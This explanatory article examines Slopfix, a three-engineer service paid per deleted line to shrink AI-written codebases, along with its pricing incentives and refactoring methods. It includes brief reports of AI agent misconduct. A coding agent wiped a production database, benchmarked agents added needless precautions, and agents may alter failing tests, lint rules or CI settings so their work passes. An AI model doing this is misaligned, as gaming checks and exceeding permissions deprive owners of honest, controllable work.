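# Slopfix: paying $10,000 a week to shrink AI-written code

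## What Slopfix offers and on what terms

Slopfix is a team of three software engineers, Maciej, Kuba and Krzysztof, who shrink programs written by AI. They launched the service in early July 2026. For $10,000, they spend a week on a client's program and try to delete an agreed share of its source code while keeping every feature working. They do much of the deleting with the same kind of AI tools that wrote the code.

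A program's source code is text, and all of it together is called the codebase. The codebase is usually kept in a repository, which also stores the history of every change. Programmers measure code in lines, normally leaving out blank lines and comments (notes for human readers that the computer ignores).

Code accumulates much faster now that coding agents write it. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, is an AI model that reads, writes and runs code in a project over many steps. People who have never programmed can use one to build an application by describing it in ordinary language and accepting the code with little or no reading, which programmers call vibe coding. On 22 May 2026, about six weeks before Slopfix opened, Mims (2026) reported in *The AI Superstars Who Say a 'Vibe Slop' Crisis Is Coming* that two engineers who had built the core of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent,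 feared such tools were flooding the world with bad and possibly dangerous code. They called it "vibe slop", combining vibe coding with "AI slop", the low-value machine-made content that fills social media. Slopfix takes its name from the same slang.

Vibe-coded programs tend to run into trouble after several months, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Slopfix' software team charges $10,000 a week to delete AI-generated code bloat* (2026). By then the codebase is too large for an agent to take in at once, and the agent starts duplicating code, writing the same or nearly the same logic in several places. Slopfix gives the example of a program with fourteen separate pieces of code for formatting dates, where one would do. Code bloat is code that could be removed without any user noticing. Removing it is a form of refactoring, which means changing how code is organised without changing what it does.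 All refactoring risks a regression, in which something that worked before the change fails after it.

### The launch and the press reports

The founder announced the service on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, under the handle zie1ony. Tom's Hardware quoted that thread in its report of 8 July 2026, so the service launched that day or shortly before. It took the terms from Slopfix's website and the founder's posts, and quoted no customer. On 15 July, Cawley (2026) covered the offer for the technology site TechRadar in *This software team will charge you $10,000 a week* and gave the three engineers' first names.

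Slopfix's engineers remove surplus code. The full headline on Cawley's report is wrong to say that they charge to "remove all AI-generated code from your systems". Few clients would want that, since a program written entirely by agents would have no code left. In Slopfix's own example, 35,000 lines remain after the week, and agents presumably wrote most of them. The engineers also use agents for the cleanup, so some of the remaining lines may be new AI-written code that replaced older code.

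Tom's Hardware emphasized the irony of a team using coding agents to undo the output of other coding agents. The founder answers that the agents supply power while the engineers make the decisions and keep the tools "on a very short leash". Outsiders can't check this from the launch material, since it concerns how three people work in private.

The same report compares Slopfix to earlier consultancies that made their money untangling code outsourced overseas, then botched moves to cloud computing, then cryptocurrency integrations. The comparison is fair, but Tom's Hardware is less convincing when it attributes a notorious accident, in which a coding agent wiped a company's production database within seconds, to the same failure that produces bloat. An agent can destroy a database because somebody gave it permission to, and it could do so just as easily from a codebase of 35,000 lines as from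 one of 100,000. A client worried about what agents are allowed to touch needs something other than the smaller codebase Slopfix sells.

Tom's Hardware also remarked that the copy on Slopfix's landing page reads like the AI slop the team promises to remove. The copy does rely on short fragments, giving the week, the three engineers and the price a sentence each. Language models write like that, but advertising copywriters did so for decades before language models existed, so style alone can't establish who wrote the page. The remark is a reason to doubt the team's care with prose, but only weak evidence against the quality of its refactoring.

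### From free analysis to warranty

A job begins with a free analysis. The prospective client gives Slopfix access to the repository, and the engineers look for code they could remove. If they conclude that they cannot shrink the codebase significantly, they turn the job down. The client has to let three strangers read its source code, which is a real drawback for many companies because a codebase can contain trade secrets and sometimes passwords that should not be there.

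The free analysis lets Slopfix take on only codebases it expects to shrink. Any average reduction it might publish would therefore describe the bloated programs it accepted, and the owner of a fairly tidy program could learn very little from it.

If the engineers accept the job, they and the client agree on a reduction target, the cut in lines of code that the team commits to before work starts. The engineers have just studied the code, but if the program really is vibe-coded, the client may never have read it and so would have little basis for judging whether a proposed cut of 40% is ambitious or timid. Such a client could reasonably have an independent programmer review the target before agreeing to it.

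The week of work then begins. Before changing anything, the engineers work with the client to list what the application does, screen by screen and endpoint by endpoint. (An endpoint is an address at which a program accepts requests from other programs.) They then cut code by merging duplicates and replacing hand-written code with existing libraries, and later use the list to check for regressions.

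The inventory matters to the agreement as much as to the engineering, because it is the closest thing the two sides have to a definition of "the same functionality". If nobody lists the export that the accountant runs once a quarter, nothing in the process protects it. The need for an inventory also limits which programs suit the offer. Three engineers and a client can probably describe a young web application in a day or two, but not a payroll system that has gathered special cases for ten years, and it would be reckless to delete half of such a system in a week.

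The price is the part of the offer that is easiest to misread. "$10,000 a week" sounds like a flat weekly rate, the way a contractor charges for time. As Cawley explains, $10,000 is what the client owes if the team hits the target. If the team falls short, the client owes less. In the launch thread, which Tom's Hardware quotes, zie1ony put it as payment in proportion to how much of the target the team reaches: "we get paid to delete code". On the plainest reading the rule is

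payment = $10,000 × (lines removed ÷ lines in the target)

Suppose the target is to cut a codebase from 100,000 lines to 35,000. If the engineers remove all 65,000 lines, the client pays $10,000, or a little over 15 cents a line. If they remove 52,000, which is 80% of the target cut, the client pays $8,000. If they remove only 26,000, the client pays $4,000 and still has 74,000 lines.

The price per deleted line therefore depends on the size of the job. A client with a 10,000-line application and a target of halving it would pay $2 per deleted line, about thirteen times as much as the client with the large codebase. The rates differ because both clients are paying for a week of the engineers' time, however many lines are deleted.

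The reported terms omit several details that would matter in a contract. It is unclear whether the client would owe more than $10,000 if the team deleted 70,000 lines against a target of 65,000. It is also unclear which lines count. Automated tests can make up a large part of the code in a well-tested project, so a client would want to know whether the team earns money by deleting them. A written agreement could settle each of these two points in a sentence.

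If three engineers each work a 40-hour week, the full fee comes to about $83 an hour per engineer. From that, the team has to pay for its AI subscriptions, the free analyses (including those of jobs it refuses) and any repairs under warranty. With 48 booked weeks a year and every target met, Slopfix would take in $480,000, or $160,000 per engineer before costs and tax. Tom's Hardware wrote that the speed at which AI-written code accumulates lets Slopfix charge "a serious premium", but it is hard to see a premium in these figures unless the engineers can do the job in much less than a week of their own time, which good agents might well allow.

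A two-week warranty begins when the week ends. If something that used to work no longer does, Slopfix fixes it. The warranty doesn't cover faults that were already in the program. The inventory records what worked beforehand, which is another reason for the client to take it seriously.

The two-week warranty is short. Plenty of code runs only at the end of the month, when a customer asks for a refund, or when the clocks change, and a regression there could stay hidden long after the warranty lapses. A client with thorough automated tests can run them within minutes or hours of the handover and catch most regressions on the first day. But people who accept code without reading it generally haven't built such tests, so the clients with the most to gain from a cleanup are likely to find their regressions too late. A buyer might do better to ask for tests to be written before the cutting starts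 than to ask for a longer warranty.

The client keeps the smaller codebase, the inventory, and a set of guardrails meant to stop the bloat from returning. The guardrails consist of written instructions for agents and automatic checks. The instructions go into a file named CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code reads when it starts work on a project. For example, a team can tell the agent to look for an existing date formatter before writing another. Some checks are lint rules, which are patterns that a program called a linter searches for in the source text, flagging each match. Others are continuous integration (CI) checks, which run automatically whenever somebody proposes a change and can block it if it fails.

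An agent may overlook an instruction in CLAUDE.md, but a CI check for duplicated code will reject it every time until someone turns the check off. The difference matters because most clients will presumably go back to building with agents soon after the cleanup. If the guardrails fail, the codebase will grow again, and the client may hire Slopfix again to fix it. Tom's Hardware says only that the guardrails are meant to slow future bloat.

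### Where the 65% comes from

The headline of Tom's Hardware's report says the team trims repositories "by up to 65%". That figure comes from Slopfix's example of a target it might agree with a client, which is to cut a project from 100,000 lines to 35,000 with the same functionality. Both line counts are illustrative, not measured, though readers usually take "up to" to mean the best result among several clients.

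The terms don't rule out a target above 65% for a worse codebase. The figure is better understood as the founder's idea of an ambitious but saleable job. By zie1ony's rough account at the launch, any experienced engineer can easily remove the first 30% of an AI-written codebase, while the next 30% is harder and is what the client should really be paying for. Together these cuts come to 60% if both figures are shares of the original codebase, or 51% if the second is a share of what remains after the first cut. Either way, a 65% cut goes beyond the part that the founder already calls hard.

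The payment rule also fits that account poorly because the team earns the same amount for every line. In the 100,000-line example, it would earn about $4,600 of its $10,000 from the easy 30,000 lines.

As of early December 2026, five months after its launch, Slopfix appears to have published no client names, no before-and-after repositories, and no figures for how much code it has removed. Some programmers doubted from the start that it would find a single paying customer, and a few thought the offer was a joke. The lack of published results does not prove them right, because companies seldom advertise that their code was a mess, and clients who share a private repository have good reason to keep the work private. An unrelated service also called slopfix, founded by someone named Igor, repairs vibe-coded apps for a quoted price, usually $30 to $100 per project.

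Still, Slopfix could demonstrate its work without any client's permission. Vibe-coded projects with public source code are easy to find. The engineers could pick one with 100,000 lines, spend their week shrinking it, and post the original and the smaller version with tests that both pass.

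## How a program can lose most of its lines and still do the same things

The same behaviour can take very different amounts of source code, so a program can shrink a great deal without its users noticing. Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues (2026), in *TRIM*, gave this idea an exact form for a patch, the set of changed lines that an agent submits to fix a bug. They imagine deleting lines from the patch for as long as the bug stays fixed. The shortest patch anyone could reach that way sets the minimum, and everything above it is surplus:

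surplus = lines in the agent's patch − lines in the shortest patch that still works

Nobody can observe everything a program does, so Mathai and colleagues accept a deletion if the tests still pass. If a deletion breaks something the tests don't cover, the damage can go unnoticed.

Their definition allows only deletion. Refactoring can remove more lines because it can also replace old code with new code. For example, one new function (a named piece of code that other code can call) could replace three existing ones, even if each of the three does useful work and has no surplus lines. A cut of 65% would probably need both deletion and replacement.

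### Why agents leave removable code

Some of the surplus is left over from trial and error. An agent fixing a bug makes a change, runs the tests, and tries something else if they fail. Mathai and colleagues found that the failed attempts often stay in the code. In one case, an agent repaired a memory leak in Linux by changing 21 lines over three rounds of testing. Only three of those lines were necessary, and they matched a human developer's fix. The agent had no reason to remove the other 18 once the tests passed.

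Duplication has a different cause. The usual explanation is that an agent that can't take in a whole codebase at once opens the files that look relevant and writes again whatever it failed to find. Willison (2025) quotes the developer Alberto Fortin, who read through months of agent-written code and found two files with similar names in the same directory, "clearly doing a very similar thing".

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* They wrote 75 series of five related tasks, set in established Python libraries, and gave them to four models, each running in two agent programs. Every task began a fresh session, but the code from earlier tasks stayed in the project. For each task, they knew which existing functions a good solution would call, and they checked whether the agent opened them and whether it used them.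 Agents opened 83.6% of the relevant library functions on the first task but only 35.4% on the fifth.

That fits the usual explanation, but how the agents treated their own earlier code does not. They opened nearly all of it every time, yet the share of relevant functions they called fell from 83.9% on the second task to 69.1% on the fifth. By the end of 50.8% of the series, the agent had rewritten the logic of at least one existing function, either the library's or its own, while the share of tests passed had barely changed.

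With one of the models, Ma and colleagues also varied what the agent was told about its earlier work. The agent called 67.8% of the relevant functions when it was given a list of its earlier functions with short descriptions, but only 29.2% when it was given their complete source code, about the same as when it was told nothing. Only the list came with encouragement to reuse functions, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the list from that of the encouragement. Still, the result suggests that fitting more of the codebase into the model's context window would not be enough to stop duplication.

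People lose track of large projects too. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) examined 92,042 review comments on agents' proposed changes in 2,034 repositories. The odds that a comment named existing code outside the change rose by about 35% with each tenfold increase in the number of code files. Farrag found a similar pattern for human-written changes, with no robust difference between the two groups. Such comments are a loose measure of duplication, since a reviewer may mention existing code for many reasons. Still, some of what people blame on agents may come from the size of the project.

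Agents also guard against failures that cannot happen. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models over 9,600 runs, using 200 pairs of coding tasks that differed in a single fact. For example, the project in one version showed that a certain kind of invalid input could never arrive, and the other version omitted that assurance. In 11.2% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took precautions that the stated facts made unnecessary. Claude Opus 5 did so in 58.7% of runs and completed more of the tasks. Many of these precautions were extra test runs or backups, which take time but add no lines to the program. In the category closest to bloat, where a fact in the project made the failure impossible, agents still guarded against it in 30.2% of runs, modestly below the 39.2% when nothing ruled it out.

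Tests seldom expose any of this. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, 92.7% of the runs with a needless precaution still passed. Reading the code one function at a time doesn't reliably expose it either. In *What to Cut?* (2026), Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether a function written by an agent would survive review. GPT-4o predicted that it would, praising its clear names and careful handling of data, but the function had been removed before the change was merged. Any faults it had lay in its relation to the rest of the program, and finding such faults takes tools that cover the whole codebase.

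### Recording what the program does

Slopfix's engineers could compile much of the endpoint list for their inventory mechanically, because most web frameworks keep the addresses a program responds to in a few files. Listing the screens takes more work. An entry might read "Orders: filter by date, export to a spreadsheet, refund button for managers". That is enough to check that the refund button still exists, but it doesn't specify what happens when a manager refunds a partly paid order.

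Characterisation tests record what a program does now, faults included, whereas ordinary tests check that it does what it should. A programmer runs the existing program on chosen inputs, saves the outputs, and has the computer rerun the same inputs after every change. The test fails if any output differs. Suppose a shop promises free delivery on orders above $50, but its program also gives free delivery at exactly $50. A characterisation test using a $50 order will fail if a change to the program removes the free delivery.

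One reason to preserve a fault during a cleanup is that customers or other programs may have come to rely on it. Engineers who fix faults during the cleanup also can no longer tell their intended changes from accidental ones. They can repair the delivery rule afterwards, as a separate change. Some outputs vary from run to run, so the tests usually hold the clock and any random numbers constant. The press reports on Slopfix mention no tests of this kind.

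### Finding dead and duplicated code

Dead code is code that never runs. To find it, a tool parses the source into syntax trees, which represent the code's grammatical structure, and records which functions call which. It then starts at the program's entry points, where execution can begin, such as an endpoint or a button. It marks every function they call, every function those functions call, and so on until it finds no new ones. Anything still unmarked is a candidate for deletion. A plain text search is less reliable because two dead functions that call each other both appear to be in use.

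The result is only as accurate as the list of entry points. If a server setting starts a job every night and the list omits that job, its code will appear unused. Treating tests as entry points causes the opposite error, because a function called only by its own test will appear to be in use.

Some code is useless even though it is connected to the rest of the program. Saplin's *Debloating The AI-Grown Codebase* describes cleaning up a media player that agents had written. One part of it was connected to the data storage, the screens and the phone's own software, but did nothing. Tracing calls would have marked all of that part as needed, so somebody had to ask what it was for.

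Comparing raw text misses clones that use different names, so many tools first break the code into tokens, the smallest meaningful units, and replace each name with a placeholder. The lines `total = price * quantity` and `sum = cost * count` both become `NAME = NAME * NAME`. The tools then report only long runs of matching tokens, since short runs often match by chance. Other tools compare syntax trees branch by branch, which lets them ignore layout and tolerate a few differing lines.

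Both methods work poorly when two functions reach the same result in different ways. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, expect language models to produce mostly this kind of clone, whereas people tend to copy and paste. They use a model trained on code to turn each function into a list of numbers, so that functions with similar purposes get similar lists, and then compare the lists. Ma and colleagues used a simpler test, counting a function as rewritten if the new code did not call it but did call at least 80% of the functions it relied on.

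Every method yields candidates that someone has to judge. At Slopfix the engineers do this, and according to TechRadar "the agent doesn't get a vote". Judging can take longer than searching. In Spatie's *Locally great, globally drifting*, a developer describes asking an AI to list everything wrong with a codebase and receiving about 600 lines. Some entries were real bugs, others were matters of taste, and after two days the developer had not finished the list.

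Removing needless checks takes the same kind of judgement, because some checks are essential. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) includes instructions for agents that recommend checking data where it enters the program instead of throughout. Under that rule, an engineer who finds the same test for an empty customer name in nine functions could keep one copy, at the form where people type the name. But the engineer first has to make sure that names can't enter another way, such as through an imported spreadsheet.

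### Merging three functions into one

Suppose a shop's program has separate 40-line functions for invoicing web, phone and wholesale orders. In the simplified code below, dots stand for lines that are the same in all three.

```
def web_invoice(order):
    ...
    tax = sum(round(item.price * RATE, 2) for item in order.items)
    due = order.date + days(14)
    ...

def phone_invoice(order):
    ...
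    tax = sum(round(line.price * RATE, 2) for line in order.items)
    due = order.date + days(14)
    ...

def wholesale_invoice(order):
    ...
    tax = round(sum(item.price * RATE for item in order.items), 2)
    due = order.date + days(30)
    ...
```

The web and phone versions differ only in a variable name. The wholesale version gives customers 30 days to pay instead of 14, and it calculates tax differently. It adds up the tax and rounds once, while the others round the tax on each item and then add. One function with a parameter (a value that the caller supplies) can cover all three cases:

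```
def invoice(order, wholesale=False):
    ...
    if wholesale:
        tax = round(sum(item.price * RATE for item in order.items), 2)
    else:
        tax = sum(round(item.price * RATE, 2) for item in order.items)
    due = order.date + days(14)
    if wholesale:
        due = order.date + days(30)
    ...
```

Choosing the tax calculation adds three lines and choosing the due date adds two, so the new function has 45 lines. The program has shrunk by 62.5%, from 120 lines to 45, and every invoice is the same as before.

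The rounding can change the total tax. If the tax rate is 8% and an order contains three items at $1.55, the tax on each item is 12.4 cents. Rounding the tax on each item gives a total of 36 cents, while rounding only the total gives 37. The code would look the same whether this difference was accidental or necessary. An agent may have written the wholesale function in a later session and happened to round at a different point. Or the shop's largest distributor may calculate tax on the whole order and use accounting software that rejects an invoice that is off by a cent.

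A characterisation test with those three items would record 36 cents for a web order and 37 for a wholesale one, and would catch a merge that changed either. A test with only one item would record 12 cents for both and miss the difference. Neither test can show which calculation the shop needs, so somebody has to ask the accountant or look at old invoices. The repository's history can help if a person wrote down the reason for a change, but in a vibe-coded project the agent probably wrote the history as well. If nobody knows, it is sensible to keep both calculations, which takes three lines.

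### How 100,000 lines might become 35,000

After merging clones, the engineers look for hand-written code that a library could replace. A library is a package of code that other people maintain and any program can call. The computer still has to run the library's lines, but they don't count as part of the client's codebase, so adding libraries is also a tempting way to meet a line target. Saplin replaced a home-made system for recording what the app was doing with an established library. The library also has to behave the same way as the code it replaces. For example, a home-made date reader may accept "3/7/26" where the library reports an error.

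The table shows one way in which all these cuts could add up to Slopfix's example target. The figures are invented.

| Kind of code | Lines before | Lines after | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead code | 12,000 | 0 | 12,000 |
| Abandoned features and debugging leftovers | 13,000 | 0 | 13,000 |
| Clones | 32,000 | 12,000 | 20,000 |
| Hand-written code that libraries can replace | 13,000 | 2,000 | 11,000 |
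| Needless checks and layers | 12,000 | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| Everything else | 18,000 | 18,000 | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 35,000 | 65,000 |

The clones here shrink by 62.5%, as the invoice functions did. But the target is achievable only because 82% of the codebase falls into one of the five wasteful kinds. If half of the 32,000 lines of clones were ordinary code instead, the total cut would drop from 65% to 55%.

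Saplin's media player offers a partial check on these proportions. Over a long weekend, Saplin used Claude Opus 4.8 to remove dead code, an abandoned subsystem, misplaced debugging tools and a redundant layer. The app went from 19,772 lines to 13,509, a cut of 31.7%, with all its features intact and 335 tests passing. Some of the early cuts were comments, which line counts usually exclude. The app-building toolkit also requires some files that nobody can usefully shorten, which limited the cut. The player was a fifth of the size of Slopfix's example, and its owner had insisted on tests and documentation from the start. A larger, more neglected program might well have more code to remove, but a 65% cut would be about twice as deep as this one.

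### What a checklist misses

Checking the program against the inventory after the cuts catches a missing button or a page that no longer loads, but much of what a program does never appears on screen during a normal visit.

Broken permissions are easy to miss because an engineer who tests while logged in as an administrator can open everything. If a merge has removed the rule that customers may see only their own invoices, every screen on the list still looks right to that engineer.

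Testing can also miss problems that depend on timing. A program that sells concert tickets might check how many remain a second time, just before taking payment, in case two people try to buy the last seat at the same moment. The second check looks redundant to anyone trying the program alone.

Tests seldom trigger rare errors. *AIRA* (2026), a framework for inspecting AI-generated code, describes programs that catch every error, report none, and carry on in a damaged state. A cleanup can change this behaviour for better or worse. Suppose a shop's program emails a receipt after each sale and ignores mail server failures. If an engineer removes the code that ignores the failures, believing it useless, the next mail outage could stop customers from completing their orders. If the engineer leaves it in, some customers will never get a receipt and nobody will find out.

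Scheduled jobs have no screen. A program may delete expired accounts every night or send stock figures to a supplier every Monday, and a list of screens and endpoints will leave out both jobs unless someone thinks to add them.

Other systems may also depend on the exact form of the data they receive. Of the fourteen date formatters in Slopfix's example, one might write 3 July 2026 as 2026-07-03 and another as 03/07/2026. A warehouse system that expects the second form may reject the first or, if the day and month are swapped, read the date as 7 March. Before merging the formatters, the engineers need to know where each one's output goes.

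A client can reduce these risks by adding permissions, scheduled jobs, and files exchanged with other systems to the inventory. But if nobody has read the code, the client may not know these details, and the engineers would have to work them out from the same code they are about to cut.

### The three guardrails

Tom's Hardware doesn't report what Slopfix writes in CLAUDE.md, the file of instructions for agents, but Ma and colleagues' experiment suggests including a short list of the functions that already exist and what each is for. The file could also record the reasons for decisions when they aren't clear from the code, such as why wholesale invoices round their tax differently. Somebody has to keep the file up to date. Experiments are needed to find out whether written instructions like these prevent bloat.

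Some lint rules concern style, such as the maximum length of a function, and others forbid particular ways of doing things. After merging the fourteen date formatters, an engineer could write a rule that allows only one file to use the programming language's built-in date-formatting commands. An agent that uses those commands in a new formatter elsewhere then gets an error naming the file and the line. The rule would miss a formatter that assembles the date by hand from a day, a month and a year, because a linter finds only the patterns that its rules describe.

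CI checks can both inspect the code and run the program. zmNinjaNg's *Agent development model*, the documentation of an app built with agents, describes a typical setup. For each proposed change, the CI service applies the lint rules, builds the app, tests individual functions, and runs tests that operate the web version as a user would. A project can also add a clone detector and set a limit on duplicated code, say 3% of the total. The characterisation tests from a cleanup can run there too, so that they still detect unintended changes in behaviour after the engineers have left.

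An agent that can edit the program can usually also edit its tests, lint rules and CI settings. It may change a failing test instead of the code, or switch off a lint rule that gets in the way. The owner should therefore set the repository to require a person's approval for any change to these files.

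## What paying by the deleted line rewards

Slopfix wants to "refactor vibecoded codebases back to maintainability", TechRadar reports. Maintainability is how easily and safely programmers can change a program. It is hard to measure, so the fee depends on lines removed, which anyone can count. The arrangement works only as far as deleting lines makes the code more maintainable.

### What a line is worth

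At Slopfix's example target, each deleted line earns about 15 cents, but the rate depends on the program's size. The table applies the same 65% target to three codebases and shows how fast each engineer would have to delete lines to earn the full fee in a 40-hour week.

| Codebase | Lines to delete | Fee per deleted line | Lines per engineer per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 lines | 13,000 | 77 cents | 108 |
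| 100,000 lines | 65,000 | 15 cents | 542 |
| 300,000 lines | 195,000 | 5 cents | 1,625 |

The 40-hour week is an assumption. So is a strictly proportional fee, with no minimum and no bonus for passing the target. Only the middle codebase comes from Slopfix.

In the 100,000-line example, each engineer has to delete nine lines a minute, all week, to earn the full fee, which works out to $83 an hour. Nobody can consider each line at that pace, so most of the cuts have to be made in large blocks or by agents.

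The team also has a reason to bargain for a low target. It earns $10,000 whether the target is 65,000 deleted lines or 50,000, but the lower target raises its rate from 15 cents a line to 20 and spares it the hardest cuts. A low target has one advantage for the client, because once the team reaches it, the team can check its work without losing money, provided extra deletions earn no bonus. Before then, each hour of careful checking costs the team $83 in missed deletions. A client who cares about quality should therefore want a capped fee and a target the team can reach by about Thursday.

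### Lines of code as a measure

In 1982, Apple's managers were trying to finish the software for the Lisa computer and began asking programmers how many lines of code they had written each week. Bill Atkinson had just rewritten part of QuickDraw, the Lisa's graphics library, making it six times faster and 2,000 lines shorter. He reported "-2000" for the week, and the managers soon stopped asking him for weekly figures, according to *MacPaint and QuickDraw Source Code* (Shustek, 2010).

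In the late 1980s, when IBM was developing the OS/2 operating system with Microsoft, it measured the work in K-LOCs, or thousands of lines of code, and wanted to base pay on the count. Steve Ballmer of Microsoft recalls the argument in PBS's *The Television Program Transcripts*. If a good developer needed 4,000 lines for something that would otherwise take 20,000, he asked IBM, "should we make less money?" Slopfix's pricing rewards deleting lines instead. At 15 cents a line, cutting the 20,000 lines to 4,000 would earn $2,400.

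In *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (1988), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra objected that counting lines produced encourages "insipid code", and proposed counting them as "lines spent". His argument supports paying for deleted lines up to a point, but paying this way also rewards deleting code the software needs, just as paying managers for every dollar of spending they cut rewards them for cutting necessary maintenance.

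Counting deletions has the same fault as counting additions, because every line counts the same. Deleting a fourteenth date formatter earns 15 cents a line, and so does deleting a check that keeps customers out of each other's accounts. Programmers paid to remove lines can compress their code, just as those paid to add lines can pad it. Atkinson's minus 2,000 lines was good news because he had also made the code faster and nobody was paying him by the line. Under Slopfix's rule, those deletions would have earned about $308 even if QuickDraw had become six times slower.

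Deletions are still somewhat harder to fake. A programmer can add useless lines without limit, but the team can delete only what already exists, and the program has to keep working. The starting count also predates the contract. A Hacker News commenter makes a similar point about a Microsoft engineer's goal of converting a million lines of code a month. Programmers can't inflate the number of lines waiting for conversion the way they can inflate the number they write.

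With the arrival of coding agents, companies are again boasting about how much code they add. *Lines of code got a better publicist* (Curlewis, 2026) collects examples from AI companies, including Anthropic's claim that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter and Cursor's claim that its tool writes over 100 million lines of business code a day. Such figures can keep rising whether or not the software gets better. Curlewis contrasts them with GitHub's older claim that its Copilot assistant helped developers finish tasks 55% faster, which a study could refute.

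Individuals also boast about their output. Fortune (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, saying he shipped 27 proposed code changes one day and 22 the next, all written by Claude. In *What do the 12,000 lines per day I write actually do*, a chief executive posts a picture of his daily count, and *Hot Take* quotes another who claimed 37,000 lines a day across five projects. Such totals can be badly wrong. brennan.day's *Adding Thousands of Lines to Your Codebase Isn't Impressive. It's Actually Bad* describes a project whose owner counted over 600,000 lines of AI-generated code, but only 2,417 were source code and the rest were logs of the AI's output.

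Willison (2026), in *Conceptual integrity and counting lines of code*, defends counting lines if the code is equally well tested and easy to maintain. He considers 200 lines of finished, working code an excellent day for a programmer without AI, so a thousand of the same quality would be a real gain. The same condition applies to deletion, so a 65% cut is impressive if the remaining code is at least as good as before. The line count doesn't measure that quality.

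### The multitask problem

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a worker who divides time between several tasks and whose pay follows the rule

pay = α × measured output + β

Here α is the rate per unit and β is a fixed sum. In Slopfix's large example, measured output is the number of lines removed, α is about 15 cents, and β is zero.

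In Holmstrom and Milgrom's simplest model, an hour of work takes the same effort whichever task it goes to. If only one task pays, a worker who cares only about pay and effort spends every hour on it. Raising the piece rate, α, makes the worker put in more hours, but none of them go to the unpaid task. They also assume that people don't mind working up to a point. Without a piece rate, the worker is equally happy with either task up to that point and will divide the time as the employer asks.

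Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a home-remodelling contractor. A homeowner can easily see whether the work finishes on time, but can't easily measure how carefully it was done. They prove that if a job done without any care is worthless, the best contract of this form pays a fixed sum with no bonus for speed. They use the result to explain why such bonuses are surprisingly rare in home remodelling, even though delays are common and disruptive. Commercial building contracts often include them, because commercial buyers can specify quality and check it.

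A client who has never read the code is like the homeowner, and by this argument should prefer a flat fee. But the model's assumptions only partly fit Slopfix. Merging fourteen date formatters removes lines and improves the code at the same time, and Holmstrom and Milgrom find that a piece rate makes more sense when work on one task makes the other easier. Later in the week, when the obvious duplicates are gone, each further cut needs more thought, and removing lines no longer reliably improves the code.

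Slopfix also has a reputation to protect. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that strong incentives suit independent contractors who own the assets whose value their work affects. Slopfix owns its reputation but not the codebase, so damage to the code hurts the team only if the client notices it and blames Slopfix, which could then lose future work.

Holmstrom and Milgrom note that factories that pay by the piece often watch quality closely. Slopfix's client needs to do the same, because there are several ways to hit a line target without improving the code.

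### Ways to hit the target and what prevents them

The crudest is to fit more code onto each line. Programmers do this for sport in code golf, where the shortest program wins. One standard exercise is to print the numbers from 1 to 100 with "Fizz" in place of multiples of three, "Buzz" in place of multiples of five, and "FizzBuzz" in place of multiples of both. An ordinary version in the Python language takes nine lines. A golfed one, which uses the same tricks as an example on brennan.day, takes a single line:

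```
for n in range(1, 101): print("Fizz" * (n % 3 == 0) + "Buzz" * (n % 5 == 0) or n)
```

The line count has fallen by 89%, but anyone who wants to change the rules must first work out that Python treats "true" as 1 and can multiply a word by it.

TechRadar reports that Slopfix aims for efficiency and functionality rather than code golf. That should rule out anything as blatant as the golfed program, but plenty of code is just denser than it should be. Ferris (2012), in *Read between the lines*, warned that attention to line counts encourages developers to pack as much complexity as possible into each line. Counting tokens instead of lines would remove most of the reward for doing so. The golfed program has only 31% fewer tokens than the ordinary one (34 against 49).

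Even a token count can reward bad code. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (2025) warns that minimising program size has "obvious failure modes", since the shortest program may be neither natural nor easy to extend. Its method scores code by how improbable the text is under a reference distribution, so strange tricks score worse than familiar code. It also requires the new version to pass at least as many tests as the old one. This is a better measure than line count, though few clients could check the score themselves.

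If the count excludes blank lines and comments, as line counts normally do, the team gains nothing by deleting them.

Paying by the deleted line puts error handling and security checks at risk because it rewards guessing whether code is needed over finding out. Deleting a ten-line permission check earns $1.54, too little to be a motive, but finding out whether the check is needed may take an hour, which costs the team $83 if it is still short of its target. AI-assisted work can lose such code even when nobody is paying by the line. *Are AI Slop Forks Killing Software?* (Moore, 2026) describes a copy of the software company Vercel's just-bash project, modified at Cloudflare, that had lost security-critical protections. The inventory of features is unlikely to reveal such losses, because a missing protection seldom shows on the screen.

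The reward for deleting automated tests is much larger. If 15,000 of the 100,000 lines are tests and the contract counts them, deleting them all earns about $2,300 and removes the client's best means of finding regressions. No reported safeguard covers this directly. Leaving tests out of both the starting and final counts would remove this incentive. It would also avoid penalizing careful engineers who write new tests before they start cutting. If tests counted, adding 3,000 lines of them would reduce the team's pay by about $460.

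Moving code out of the codebase lowers the count too. Replacing home-made code with a well-maintained library is often an improvement, but the client then depends on outside maintainers and has to install their updates. A team could also move the client's own code into a separate package, which would shorten the codebase without simplifying anything. The reported terms don't cover either case. The client could ask to approve each new library and count relocated code as still present.

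The inventory protects only the features it lists. The team helps write it and can earn money by deleting the code for anything left off. A forgotten 1,500-line report generator would earn the team about $230. Clients should check the inventory against their server logs to see whether it omits any features people use. If clients want to drop an old feature, they should do so before agreeing on the target, because otherwise they pay the engineers for a decision that required no engineering work.

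Slopfix's practice of refusing hopeless jobs reduces all these temptations. When a codebase is full of duplicates, honest cuts are the quickest way to reach the target. But the free analysis can be wrong. Suppose the engineers promise to delete 65,000 lines and discover on Wednesday that they can safely delete only 45,000. The other 20,000 lines account for about $3,080 of the $10,000 fee.

Proportional payment at least avoids putting too much weight on the last few lines, which could be worth the entire fee if the team received $10,000 for reaching the target and nothing otherwise. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay for Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) defends payment at a constant rate on similar grounds, because it keeps the incentive steady and leaves less room for gaming.

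### Faults that outlast the warranty

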